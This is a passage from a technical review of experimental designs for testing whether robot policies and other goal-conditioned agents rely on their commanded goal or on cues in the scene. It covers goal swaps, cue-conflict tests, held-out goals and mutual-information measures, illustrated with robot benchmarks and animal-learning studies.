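The gain from 5.8% to 54.6% is also a competence check. The robot started from the same saved states with the same network, so in at least half of those states it was physically possible to finish the new task in the time allowed. The gain also shows that the network's predictions still differed usefully between instructions. A goal-blind policy could succeed at most one time in three here, because each saved state comes with three possible new tasks, and 54.6% is well above that.

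The gains on LIBERO are much smaller, and for π0.5 most of them don't depend on identifying the competing tasks. *DERAIL* also tested Fang and colleagues' guidance method, which amplifies the instruction's effect. With a switch at step 25, this method raised π0.5's success to 41.1%, compared with 44.4% for steering, a difference of three runs out of 90. The choice of method mattered more for OpenVLA-OFT. With a switch at step 10, amplification lowered its success from 41.1% to 35.6%, while steering raised it to 65.6%.

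Steering requires a list of the tasks that might interfere and, in its full form, demonstrations of each. A simpler version steers away from only the old instruction. It raised π0's success rate in the middle CALVIN range from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method. Steering away from every other task, whether or not its path was nearby, reached only 23.3%.

Steering also helped on a real robot arm. The experimenters trained π0 to lift a red or a blue block of the same shape, then tested it by switching the instruction at step 30. The robot lifted the newly named block in 8 of 40 trials without steering and in 24 of 40 with it.

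### Training robots to switch

Steering corrects the actions without changing the policy, whereas the earlier *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds switching into the policy. Its model receives the current and previous instructions and an estimate of whether the robot is touching an object. Along with its actions, the model predicts one of three modes: continuing the task, reversing its recent movements to put an object back, or moving toward the usual starting position for the new task.

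The training needs no demonstrations of switching. To teach reversal, Li and colleagues take a demonstration in which the robot is holding something, pair it with the wrong instruction, and train the model to play the movements backward. If the robot isn't touching anything, they train the model to move the arm in a straight line in joint space to the new task's starting position. Both maneuvers take the arm away from positions associated with the old task, which makes a mid-episode switch more like changing the goal at the start of an episode.

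The experiment used nine pairs of tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite, with the goal switch timed by what the robot was doing instead of by step count. An early switch came before the robot touched an object, a middle one during contact, and a late one after the action.

| Policy | No switch | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
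| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

These figures are consistent with *DERAIL*'s finding that ordinary VLAs switch badly once they are well into a task, but the rates aren't comparable because Li and colleagues also require the robot to put a held object back before starting the new task. A robot that dropped the old object and then followed the new instruction exactly would fail. Since nobody trained π0 or OpenVLA-OFT to put objects back, their middle scores understate how often they respond to the new goal. In the late condition, if the old action is already over, the robot has little left to persist with, so a poor score may mostly reflect an unfamiliar starting position. A fresh run of the new task from that position would help test this.

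In a harder test, Li and colleagues interrupted each task with the next in a chain of six. SwitchVLA completed the chain in 50.0% of simulated trials and 54.2% of real ones, while every baseline failed at the first switch. Complete failure in 12 trials doesn't show that a policy can never switch, since one that succeeds at 10% of middle switches would still fail all 12 about 28% of the time.

ReSteer, a 2026 method by Zhenyang Chen and colleagues, trains the policy directly on examples of switching tasks. As *DERAIL* describes it, the method uses a measure based on mutual information to look for states where the policy's actions depend only weakly on the instruction. It then constructs movements that connect a half-finished old task to a matching stage of the new one, fine-tunes the policy on them, and trains it again on its own successful switches.

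*DERAIL* adapted ReSteer's public code to π0.5 and compared this version with fine-tuning on successful steered runs. Both methods used the same number of added examples, and neither fine-tuned policy used steering during the test.

| π0.5 on LIBERO | Switch at step 40 | Step 50 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching examples | 28.9% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| ReSteer, both stages | 31.1% | 32.2% | 30.0% |
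| Steered runs, two rounds | 46.7% | 42.2% | 37.8% |

The developers of a competing method ran this test of ReSteer on a benchmark they designed, so it may not show ReSteer at its best. But both kinds of training raised success at all three switching times. In ordinary demonstrations, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, so there are almost no examples of leaving one task for another. Training a policy only on such demonstrations does little to make it keep using its instruction once the gripper is close to an object.

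## Setting the goal input against cues in the environment

A goal swap changes the command but not the scene, so it tests the command only against the cues already in the scene. A cue-conflict test also varies the cue. In the two-door room, the experimenter picks the commanded color at random and separately chooses whether the lamp matches it, contradicts it or stays dark. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy goes through the commanded door.

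| Policy | Lamp agrees | Lamp off | Lamp disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lamp-follower that guesses in the dark | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Policy that reads its goal only in the dark | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Inverter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% |

As with goal swaps, the runs where the lamp matches the goal input separate the inverter from the lamp-follower. The new condition, with the lamp off, separates the lamp-follower from the policy that reads its goal only in the dark. The lamp-follower performs at chance, while the other policy follows its goal input every time, which shows that the input works but the lamp overrides it when lit.

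### An index of goal reliance

The runs where goal and cue disagree give a simple index:

goal reliance = faithful / (faithful + default).

The index is 1 for an agent that always does the commanded task, 0 for one that always does the default task, and 0.5 for the coin-flipper. Because the coin-flipper scores 0.5 even though neither the goal nor the lamp affects its policy, the index has to be read alongside the results from the "agree" condition.

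The index also ignores runs in which the agent completed neither task. On LIBERO-CF, where the scene favors one task and the instruction names another, π0 and π0.5 have the same index, 0.18, calculated from the success rates that Fang and colleagues report. But assuming that no run completed both tasks, π0 completed neither in about 45% of runs and π0.5 in about 26%.

Because the index leaves out these "other" outcomes, it can rise even when performance gets worse. In the suite with unseen objects, guiding π0 with a second, image-only model raised its index from 0.05 to 0.10, although success on the commanded tasks fell from 2.7% to 2.1%. The index rose only because the default rate dropped from 52.9% to 19.2%, while the share of runs that completed neither task grew from about 44% to 79%.

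Differences in skill can bias the index too. In one of Fang and colleagues' real-robot scenes, π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of lifting a roll of tape and one each of lifting a mustard bottle and a Pringles can. When told to lift the mustard or the Pringles, it went for the commanded object in 14 of 20 runs and lifted it in 5. It went for the tape in 3 runs and lifted it each time. The index is 0.82 based on attempts and 0.63 based on completed lifts. An agent is usually better at its default task, so an index based on completion tends to understate how often the goal determined the choice.

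### How strong a lamp it takes

A conflict test with one lamp gives one number, which depends on that lamp. Varying the lamp's brightness shows where the agent's behavior changes sides. As an invented example, take a policy whose choice depends on both inputs, with the lamp counting for more as it gets brighter. If b is the brightness, from 0 to 1, and the lamp contradicts the goal, then

ln [P(commanded door) / P(lamp's door)] = α − βb.

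Here α is the weight of the goal and β the weight of the lamp at full brightness. When the lamp agrees with the goal, the minus sign becomes a plus. With α = 2 and β = 4, the policy goes through the commanded door at these rates:

| Brightness | Lamp agrees | Lamp disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 27% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 12% |

Every run here ends at one of the two doors, so the last column is also the reliance index. The policy switches from mostly following the goal to mostly following the lamp as brightness b rises past α/β = 0.5. An experimenter who tested only at full brightness would conclude that the lamp controls this policy, and one who tested only at 0.25 would conclude that the goal does. Ordinary episodes with a bright lamp wouldn't show which one controls it, because the policy would succeed in 95.4% of them, barely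 more than the lamp-follower's 95%.

The crossing point summarizes the results better than any single row. The reader has no crossing point because its β is zero. The lamp-follower has α = 0, so it goes to the lamp's door more often than not as soon as the lamp has any effect. With a robot, the experimenter could vary how much of the default object is visible or how close it is to the gripper.

### Older conflict designs and their controls

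Psychologists used this design on rats long before anyone applied it to robots. In a plus-shaped maze, a rat that always starts from one arm and always finds food in another can learn either where the food is or which way to turn. Both produce the same behavior during training. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, distinguished the two by occasionally starting the rat from the arm opposite its usual start, where the usual turn leads away from the food's usual place.

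They gave each rat one such trial on day 8 and another on day 16. Three minutes before each trial, they injected one of two brain regions with either lidocaine, which temporarily silences brain tissue, or saline, as a control for the injection itself.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | went to the place | made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | made the usual turn |
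| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | went to the place | went to the place |

By day 16 the saline rats had shifted to the habitual turn. But rats with a silenced caudate nucleus still went to the right place, so the knowledge of the place had survived, and in the saline rats the habit was overriding it. An agent with a reliance index of zero could likewise still have knowledge that a habit overrides.

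In an earlier version of the maze test, the conflict failed to separate the two explanations. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a 1948 experiment in which Blodgett and McCutchan put a single reflective disc outside the maze, then moved it to the other side of the room for the test. They counted a rat that followed the disc as having learned a place. But running toward a disc can also be a habit, so later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and moved the rat's starting point instead.

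Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether a trained action persists as a habit or depends on the current value of its result. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the other group an aversion to the free food. When both groups got the lever back, the group with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

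The second group was included because illness or a bad experience with any food might reduce pressing in general. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food during the main test, so the rats couldn't learn during it that pressing now led to food they disliked.

A later experiment shows why the reward should be left out of the test. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water. They then made half the rats ill immediately afterward and the other half six hours later, too late to cause an aversion to the sugar. In a test without sugar, the two groups performed the first action equally often. In a test with sugar, both groups began at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion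 soon reduced both actions. If the rats had been tested only with sugar, the results would have suggested that the changed value already controlled the first action, when the rats actually learned to reduce it during the test.

The equivalent precaution for an artificial agent is to freeze its weights, clear its memory between runs and withhold any signal of success. Once its weights are frozen, a robot policy that receives only current images can't learn from earlier conflicts, but an agent that keeps a history of past attempts still can.

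*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested image recognition with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Standard networks mostly named the texture, whereas people mostly named the shape. The paper's measure of shape bias is the reliance index with shape in place of the goal, and it also leaves out answers that match neither cue. The researchers made the pictures from originals that the networks classified correctly, so an inability to recognize the original objects can't explain why the networks chose the texture.

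In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so color influenced its choice more than shape did.

Their better-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. In testing, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent usually ran past it to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles as well as before, so a general loss of skill doesn't explain why it missed the coin.

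An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin without looking for it, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin had some influence on them. A test of a goal input needs the same kind of baseline wherever the agent's default path might complete the commanded task by chance.

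The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin during training, but it had no goal input specifying the coin. The experiment shows that the agent learned a proxy, moving right, that had always led to the reward. It is sometimes taken as a case of an AI disobeying its goal, but without a goal input it can't show a cue overriding a command.

The conflict alone also doesn't show which proxy the agent follows. An agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would pass the coin just as one that heads right would. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to settle on "move right".

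### Taking the cue away

The experimenter can also remove the cue and test whether the agent then follows the goal. Fang and colleagues did this in the competence check described earlier. Removing the default object raised average success from 20.0% to 40.0% and contact with the commanded object from 39.0% to 64.4%.

| Model | Touches default object when present | Touches commanded object: default present / removed | Completes commanded task: default present / removed |
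|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 84.7% | 6.8% / 31.9% | 1.1% / 14.4% |
| π0 | 37.1% | 70.9% / 92.7% | 34.4% / 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 61.3% | 39.3% / 68.5% | 24.4% / 54.4% |
| Average | 61.0% | 39.0% / 64.4% | 20.0% / 40.0% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the default objects draw the arm away from the commanded ones. But a scene with one fewer object may also be easier, with less in the gripper's way and a clearer view of the target.

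The results after contact give some idea of how much each explanation contributes. If removing the object had only changed which object the arm reached for, the models should have completed the task about as often as before once they touched the right object. But the ratio of successes to contacts rose from 16% to 45% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 49% to 55% for π0 and from 62% to 79% for π0.5. If these ratios had stayed the same, average success would have risen only to about 31%. So roughly 11 of the 20 points come from reaching the commanded object more often, and the other 9 from finishing the task more often after touching it.

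Those 9 points could reflect an easier task, or competition that continues after contact, as when an arm brushes the commanded object on its way to the default one. The success and contact rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Even the increase in contact doesn't prove that the arm followed the instruction, because an arm whose usual target is gone might go to whatever object is left, which will sometimes be the commanded one. OpenVLA-OFT touched the default object in 84.7% of runs, but removing that object raised contact with the commanded one by only 25 percentage points. So in most of the runs where the arm would have touched the default object, removing it didn't lead the arm to the commanded one.

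Two more conditions would resolve this ambiguity. The experimenter could replace the default object with an unfamiliar block of the same size, which would remove the learned association but keep the clutter. The experimenter could also give two different commands with the default object removed, to test whether the instruction determines which remaining object the arm goes for. If the arm went to the same object under both commands, it would be following a second default rather than the instruction.

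### Training against the cue

A cue becomes strong because training rarely contradicts it, so adding training examples that contradict it should weaken it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it. The location cue was harder to weaken in a maze where the cheese was always near the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

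For agents that follow instructions, the equivalent is to pair the same image with several instructions, each with a different action. Recording more such cases is expensive, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings.

1. A vision-language model looks at a moment in a recording and proposes another task that the robot could have done from there. If the robot was putting corn in a pot and a plate is nearby, the new task could be putting the corn on the plate.
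2. A second model breaks the new task into a short command, such as "move the corn to the plate".
3. A simpler policy, which already follows short commands reliably, generates the movements. The image, the new instruction and these movements become a training example.

The robot never carries out these movements, and many of the labels are wrong. Human judges accepted only about 70% of the alternative labels generated for navigation recordings. But the examples make the action hard to predict from the image alone, which the policy needs in order to learn from the instruction.

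Glossop and colleagues generated about 500,000 such examples from 60,000 recordings of a robot arm, then compared a VLA trained on them with an otherwise identical one trained on the original labels. Each model attempted six tasks ten times with only the relevant objects on the table, then ten times with distractors. Without distractors, a policy could infer the task from the image. In those runs, the standard model succeeded 32 times out of 60 and the retrained one 35 times, so the two were about equally skilled. With distractors, the standard model fell to 19. The paper again reports 35 for the retrained model, although its results for the six tasks add up to 32.

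The retrained model succeeded nearly as often with the same clutter as without it, so clutter alone doesn't explain the standard model's drop. Glossop and colleagues write that the standard model often wavered between plausible actions, such as putting something in the pot or on the cloth. We would expect this from a policy that learned a mixture of tasks from the image and selects among them again at every step. It may start toward the pot, then switch to the cloth before it gets there.

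The paper describes the wavering but doesn't count how often it happened, and results on the individual tasks suggest that wavering doesn't fully explain the failures. With distractors present, the standard model put the mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 runs when told to, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when told to. Without distractors, it had put the mushroom in the pot 8 times. If the plate was on the table in all three cases, a preference for the plate could produce these figures. Recording where the mushroom ended up would distinguish a fixed default from wavering. Wavering belongs under "other" and so doesn't enter the reliance index.

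The paper also describes the standard model as largely ignoring language in its navigation tests, where a wheeled robot received instructions such as "move along the windows". The standard model did much worse than the retrained one overall. But when told to pass to the left or right of a pillar, it succeeded in all five runs for each instruction, while the retrained model succeeded in one of five for each. Unless the robot started from a different position for each instruction, the standard model must have used the words in those runs.

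### What the result depends on

The history of the maze experiments shows why a conflict result shouldn't be read as a fixed trait. For about a decade, psychologists argued over whether rats naturally learn places or turns, and laboratories kept getting opposite results. Goodman's review attributes the disagreement to differences in experimental conditions. Long training (as in Packard and McGaugh's experiment), stress and bare surroundings favored learning turns, while plentiful visible landmarks favored learning places. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners.

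Conflict tests also put agents in situations that training made rare or impossible, and following the cue there may be what good training should produce. Suppose that a policy in the two-door room identifies the commanded color correctly in only 90% of runs, because it processes instructions imperfectly. In training, the lamp matches the goal 95% of the time. When the color it identifies differs from the lamp's, there are two possibilities:

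- It identified the wrong color and the lamp is right, which happens in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of runs.
- It identified the right color and the lamp is wrong, which happens in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of runs.

The lamp is therefore right in 68% of these disagreements, and following it raises the policy's success rate from 90% to 95%. A policy that learns to use its goal input only when the lamp is off will follow 90% of commands with the lamp off and none when the experimenter sets the lamp to contradict them. Its reliance index would be zero, even though the goal input is useful and the policy makes the best use of the evidence it had in training.

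An agent with a low index may therefore still follow its goal input when no strong cue competes with it, while a cue stronger than the one tested may override the goal input even in an agent with a high index.

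## Testing goals that were absent from training

In the two-door room, swapping red for blue can't distinguish the reader from the lookup policy, which treats every goal other than blue as red. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to command a held-out goal, one never commanded in training.

Suppose the agent has only received red and blue as goals, and the corridor gains a green door and an orange door. The table includes three more policies that would pass every test that swaps the red and blue goals.

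| Policy | Commanded green | Commanded orange |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | green | orange |
| Lookup policy | red | red |
| Policy that substitutes the most similar trained color | blue | red |
| Policy that picks any unfamiliar door when the command is unfamiliar | green or orange | green or orange |
| Policy that stalls when the command is unfamiliar | none | none |

If green were the only new door, a policy that picks unfamiliar doors would always pass, even if it couldn't tell green from orange. The scene should therefore include at least two new goals.

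An agent that carries out a trained goal instead of the new one may be using a lookup, while one that stalls or wanders has probably been disrupted by the unfamiliar input. But an agent that goes to the red door under both new commands may also be one that always goes there in this scene, whatever the command. Commanding blue from the same start distinguishes these two explanations, because a lookup policy will go to the blue door and a goal-blind policy won't.

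### What can be new about a goal

An agent that fails on a new goal may be unable to carry it out, and how to check for this depends on what is new about the goal.

| What is new | Example | Control for inability |
|---|---|---|
| A value between trained values | "move to 15 cm" after training on 10 and 20 cm | command 10 and 20 cm from the same start |
| A combination of familiar parts | "blue window" after training on blue doors and red windows | command a blue door and a red window in the same scene |
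| The scene | "lift the butter" where training only ever commanded the soup | remove the soup, or put it where the butter was and command the soup |
| The content | "lift the basketball" when no training example had one | leave only the basketball in reach and tell the agent to lift the object |

When goals are values on a scale, a graph of achieved against commanded values shows the errors clearly. An agent that looks up the nearest trained goal produces a staircase, while one that has learned a general mapping produces a line. Schaul and colleagues ran an early test of untrained goals in a grid world, holding out half of the possible goals during training.

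### Unfamiliar objects

Fang and colleagues ran a small test of two new goals on a real robot in one scene. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of lifting a cup and none of lifting the Rubik's Cube or the basketball. The table shows which object the robot went for in ten trials of each command.

| Commanded | Went for cup | Went for cube | Went for basketball | Lifted commanded object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
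| Cup | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Rubik's Cube | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Basketball | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

If the robot had only been looking up commands from fine-tuning, it would have gone to the cup every time. It is also unlikely that the robot was picking an unfamiliar object at random, because it went for one of the two new objects in 16 trials and chose the right one in 13, which would happen only about 1% of the time by guessing.

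Fang and colleagues count all four wrong choices under the cube command as counterfactual failures, their term for falling back on trained behavior. But in three of the four, the robot went for the basketball, which was never a target during fine-tuning, so those errors look more like confusion between two unfamiliar objects. Under the basketball command, the robot chose the cup in all three errors, which does fit falling back on trained behavior.

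The models do much worse in LIBERO-CF's OOD suite, where 15 tasks name objects absent from their fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5 touched the named object in 20.7% of trials and completed the command in 6.9%, but completed the scene's default task in 69.6%.

The benchmark's Object suite suggests that the unfamiliar objects are not the cause of this. Its commands name familiar objects that were never the target in that scene during training.

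| Model | Touches commanded object if familiar | Touches commanded object if unseen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| π0 | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| π0.5 | 11.4% | 20.7% |
| X-VLA | 1.4% | 27.3% |

All four models touched the commanded object more often when it was absent from training. The comparison is rough because the suites use different tasks, but it suggests that the models' tendency to perform the default task interferes with following commands more than an unfamiliar object does.

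Handling the object also seems to be a problem. π0.5's successes in the OOD suite equal a third of its contacts with the commanded object, compared with 62% in the Spatial suite. Removing the default object, as Fang and colleagues did for the Spatial suite, would better show how well the arm handles unseen objects when nothing competes with them.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

gSCAN, published by Ruis and colleagues in 2020, was an early benchmark for recombined instructions. An agent in a grid world receives commands such as "walk to the red square". In one test, red squares had never been targets in training, although other red objects and other squares had. In another, the target was to the southwest. No training target had been in that direction, although the agent had walked both south and west. The baseline network was nearly perfect on ordinary test examples, usually failed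 on red squares and never succeeded on southwest targets. The southwest failures don't show that the network misread the command, because the words were familiar and only the route was new.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried recombination on a far larger scale. Goals in their simulated 3D world, XLand, consist of simple relations (being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, and the negations of these), which can be joined with "and" and "or". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The agent receives this formula as its goal input and earns a reward at every time step when the formula is true.

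After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every held-out test level that a human could solve. It also performed well at Capture the Flag, which was left out of training. The red player's goal in that game was to get a purple cube and a black cube onto its own patch of floor, so the game could still be described in familiar terms.

Earning some reward is weak evidence that an agent uses its goal, though. XLand's version of hide-and-seek rewards the hider whenever the seeker can't see it, so a hider that starts behind a wall earns some reward by standing still. Stooke and colleagues also describe much of the agent's behavior as generally useful rather than suited to any particular task, and such behavior could earn reward without depending on the goal. Giving the agent the seeker's goal instead of the hider's in the same world would show how much the goal affects its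 behavior.

One observation does suggest that the agent reads its goals. It tries things out until it recognizes that it has reached a rewarding state, even though its inputs don't include the reward. The most obvious way to recognize such a state is to compare the state of the world with the goal.

Robots have had more trouble with recombined goals. Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO's untrained tasks from objects and actions that all appear in LIBERO's training data. They made one new task for each of the 40 originals and tested each model 50 times per task. OpenVLA and π0 each failed all 2,000 trials, and π0.5 completed 22, or about 1%.

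Another part of the same benchmark checks competence by keeping the trained instruction but moving the objects. OpenVLA also scored zero here, and π0 succeeded only occasionally on two tasks. Because these policies often fail even a trained task once the objects have moved, their failures on new tasks are weak evidence about whether they interpreted the command correctly.

The evidence about π0.5 is stronger. On four tasks in the Goal suite, it succeeded in 88% to 98% of trials when the objects were in new positions, so it could adapt its movements on those tasks. On the new tasks derived from those four, it succeeded in one trial out of 50 each. But the benchmark records only success, so we can't tell whether the robot did the old task, did another trained task or moved aimlessly in the failed trials.

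Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *APT* that a policy can do considerably better on these tasks. Their method, also called APT, trains the policy in two stages. In the first stage, the part of the network that generates movements learns from images and actions alone. The second stage adds the instruction and trains the whole policy.

Xu and colleagues' method, APT, first trains a robot's movement generator without showing it the goal instruction. They argue that a generator starting from scratch learns to predict actions from the image, because the image usually reveals the task, but that one that has already learned what the image can teach it can reduce its remaining error only by using the instruction. Fang and colleagues found that hiding instructions at random weakened a policy's response to language. The results may differ because APT always shows the instruction in its second stage.

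The table averages results over LIBERO-PRO's four suites. LangForce, the training method by Lian and colleagues, rewards a policy for making its actions depend on the instruction.

| Policy | Trained commands, moved objects | New commands |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

On the original LIBERO tasks, APT scores 96.1% and π0.5 scores 96.9%, so these scores don't predict the gap between them on new commands. APT's average for new commands combines a 62% success rate on Spatial tasks with rates of only 12% to 20% in the other suites. Since APT does equally badly when the command is familiar but the objects have moved, many of its failures may have little to do with how it interprets the goal.

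Commands can also be combined in sequence. Zhou and colleagues found that a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. They interpret this as a lack of understanding, but the arm may not have been able to turn the knob with the bowl already on the stove. The second command should therefore also be tested from that state.

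Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with a better control. A real robot had two tasks, one to store items in a box and close it, and the other to put an object on a plate. All the objects were familiar, and both π0.5 and APT succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time. When given the two commands one after the other, the policies performed about equally well, even with new wording. When a single prompt contained both commands, π0.5 nearly always failed, while APT still did well. π0.5 typically kept trying to put everything in the box, including the object meant for the plate.

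The physical work is the same either way, so poor motor control can't explain the difference. But giving the commands separately also tells the robot when to move on, whereas with the combined prompt it has to detect that the first task is finished. π0.5 might be able to follow both halves of the prompt and still get stuck on the first. Starting it with the box already closed and giving it the full prompt would show which problem it has.

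### When the scene doesn't give the task away

New goals are hard to test in LIBERO because its fixed pairings of scene and task give policies a strong default behavior that competes with any unfamiliar command. Xu and colleagues also used a simulated benchmark that avoids this problem. Each scene contains four objects drawn from a set of 25, and the command names one of the four at random and one of two containers, so a policy that can't see the command would succeed at most one time in eight.

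The table gives success rates for the same network trained in one stage and in two, along with π0.5.

| Policy | Trained objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT's network, one stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| APT's network, two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 84% | 70% | 86% | 50% |

All three policies succeed far more often than one time in eight on unseen objects, so they must be using the new commands. Two-stage training raised success by 10 points on trained objects and by 28 on unseen ones, which suggests that it improved more than general skill. π0.5 sometimes mistakenly grasped another object of a similar color, and in a cluttered real-world version it mistook an eggplant for grapes. In these errors, it substituted a similar object for the requested one rather than reverting to one fixed task.

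*LIBERO-X* also tries to weaken the link between scene and task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene. They fine-tuned five models on this data and tested them at five levels of difficulty, each keeping the changes from the levels before it.

| Level | What it adds | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | small shifts in position | 65.2% |
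| 2 | larger shifts | 53.2% |
| 3 | rearranged objects and extra clutter | 36.0% |
| 4 | changed appearance, unseen targets and lookalike objects | 24.1% |
| 5 | reworded instructions | 18.0% |

Most of the drop in success occurs before the tests introduce new goals. The relevant comparison is within Level 4, where π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of trials with lookalike objects in the scene but only 7.2% of those with unseen targets. The other four models scored between 7.5% and 16.9% with lookalikes and at most 2.1% with unseen targets. Level 5 adds no new goals because its reworded instructions still describe the same tasks.

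Wang and colleagues attribute failures with unfamiliar objects to difficulty connecting instructions to those objects. That may be right, but unfamiliar objects can also be harder to grip. The time limit is 1.1 times the average human time, so a slow but correct attempt counts as a failure. Recording which object the gripper reached for would help separate these explanations.

They also claim that varied training movements matter more than the amount of data. Their evidence is that OpenVLA-OFT scored 29.0% at Level 1 after training on LIBERO-X, but only 0.9% after training on more than 20,000 trajectories from LIBERO-Plus. But Level 1 closely resembles the LIBERO-X training data and was unfamiliar to the model trained on LIBERO-Plus, so the gap could reflect that resemblance, the more varied movements, or both.

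### How far a success extends

Success on a held-out goal is evidence about how an agent handles similar goals. XLand's agent was tested on goals written as formulas using a fixed set of relations, with movable objects in three colors and four shapes. Its results support a general mapping from goals to behavior within that space, but they don't extend to goals that require a new relation, such as "taller than".

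The number of goals matters more here than the number of trials. If an agent would fail on a fraction f of the goals in some region, the chance that it succeeds on all of k goals drawn at random is (1 − f)ᵏ. At the usual 5% level, success on all of 15 goals rules out failure rates above about 18%, but success on both of two goals rules out only those above about 78%. In one real-robot test by Xu and colleagues, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. Only two unseen objects were targets, so the result is good evidence about those two but much weaker evidence about unseen objects in general.

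Pretraining makes the label "held-out" less certain. Researchers usually call an object unseen if it was absent from the fine-tuning data, but π0.5 had already learned from large amounts of robot and internet data. If its pretraining included a robot lifting a basketball on command, then "lift the basketball" was a trained goal, and a large enough lookup table could handle it. This earlier exposure is not a problem for Fang and colleagues, who want to know whether knowledge from pretraining survives fine-tuning, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to show that the policy can follow goals it has never been trained on.

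APT has the same complication, because one of its pretraining datasets contains 244,000 pick-and-place trajectories with more than 3,000 objects. Xu and colleagues also trained a version without this large-scale pretraining, which still generalized to some extent but did much worse on unseen objects. The policy may have learned a more general skill from pretraining, or the pretraining data may have included objects much like the test ones. Searching that data for the test objects and commands would help distinguish these explanations.

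## Measuring mutual information between goals, actions and outcomes

A goal swap produces a table of commanded and achieved goals, which has a hundred cells if there are ten goals. Mutual information reduces this table to one number, which measures how much an observer can learn about what the agent does from the commanded goal. Researchers can compute it for single actions or whole episodes.

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a goal G with probabilities p(g),

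H(G) = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g).

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, ten have 3.32 bits, and a goal that never changes has none. The conditional entropy H(G|X) is the uncertainty about G that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(G;X) = H(G) − H(G|X).

The mutual information between a goal G and a variable X, such as the agent's action, is zero only if G and X are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing either one reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

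### Goals and actions

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, whose partner or rival, Bob, has to guess her goal by watching her. Alice maximizes her reward plus β·I(A;G|S), where I(A;G|S) is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G, given the state S. She learns to reveal her goal through her actions when β is positive and to hide it when β is negative. If the mutual information is zero, Bob can't guess her goal from her actions any better than chance.

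The formula follows from the definition. In a fixed state s, the goal's information about the action is

I(A;G|S=s) = H(A|s) − H(A|s,G).

Someone who doesn't know the goal expects the goal-averaged policy, π̄(a|s) = Σ_g p(g)·π(a|s,g), which Strouse and colleagues describe as the agent's habit. Writing out both entropies and combining them gives

I(A;G|S=s) = Σ_g p(g) Σ_a π(a|s,g) · log₂ [π(a|s,g) / π̄(a|s)].

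The inner sum is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In a given state, action-goal mutual information is the average KL divergence between the agent's action distribution under each goal and its action distribution averaged over goals. Averaging over states then gives I(A;G|S).

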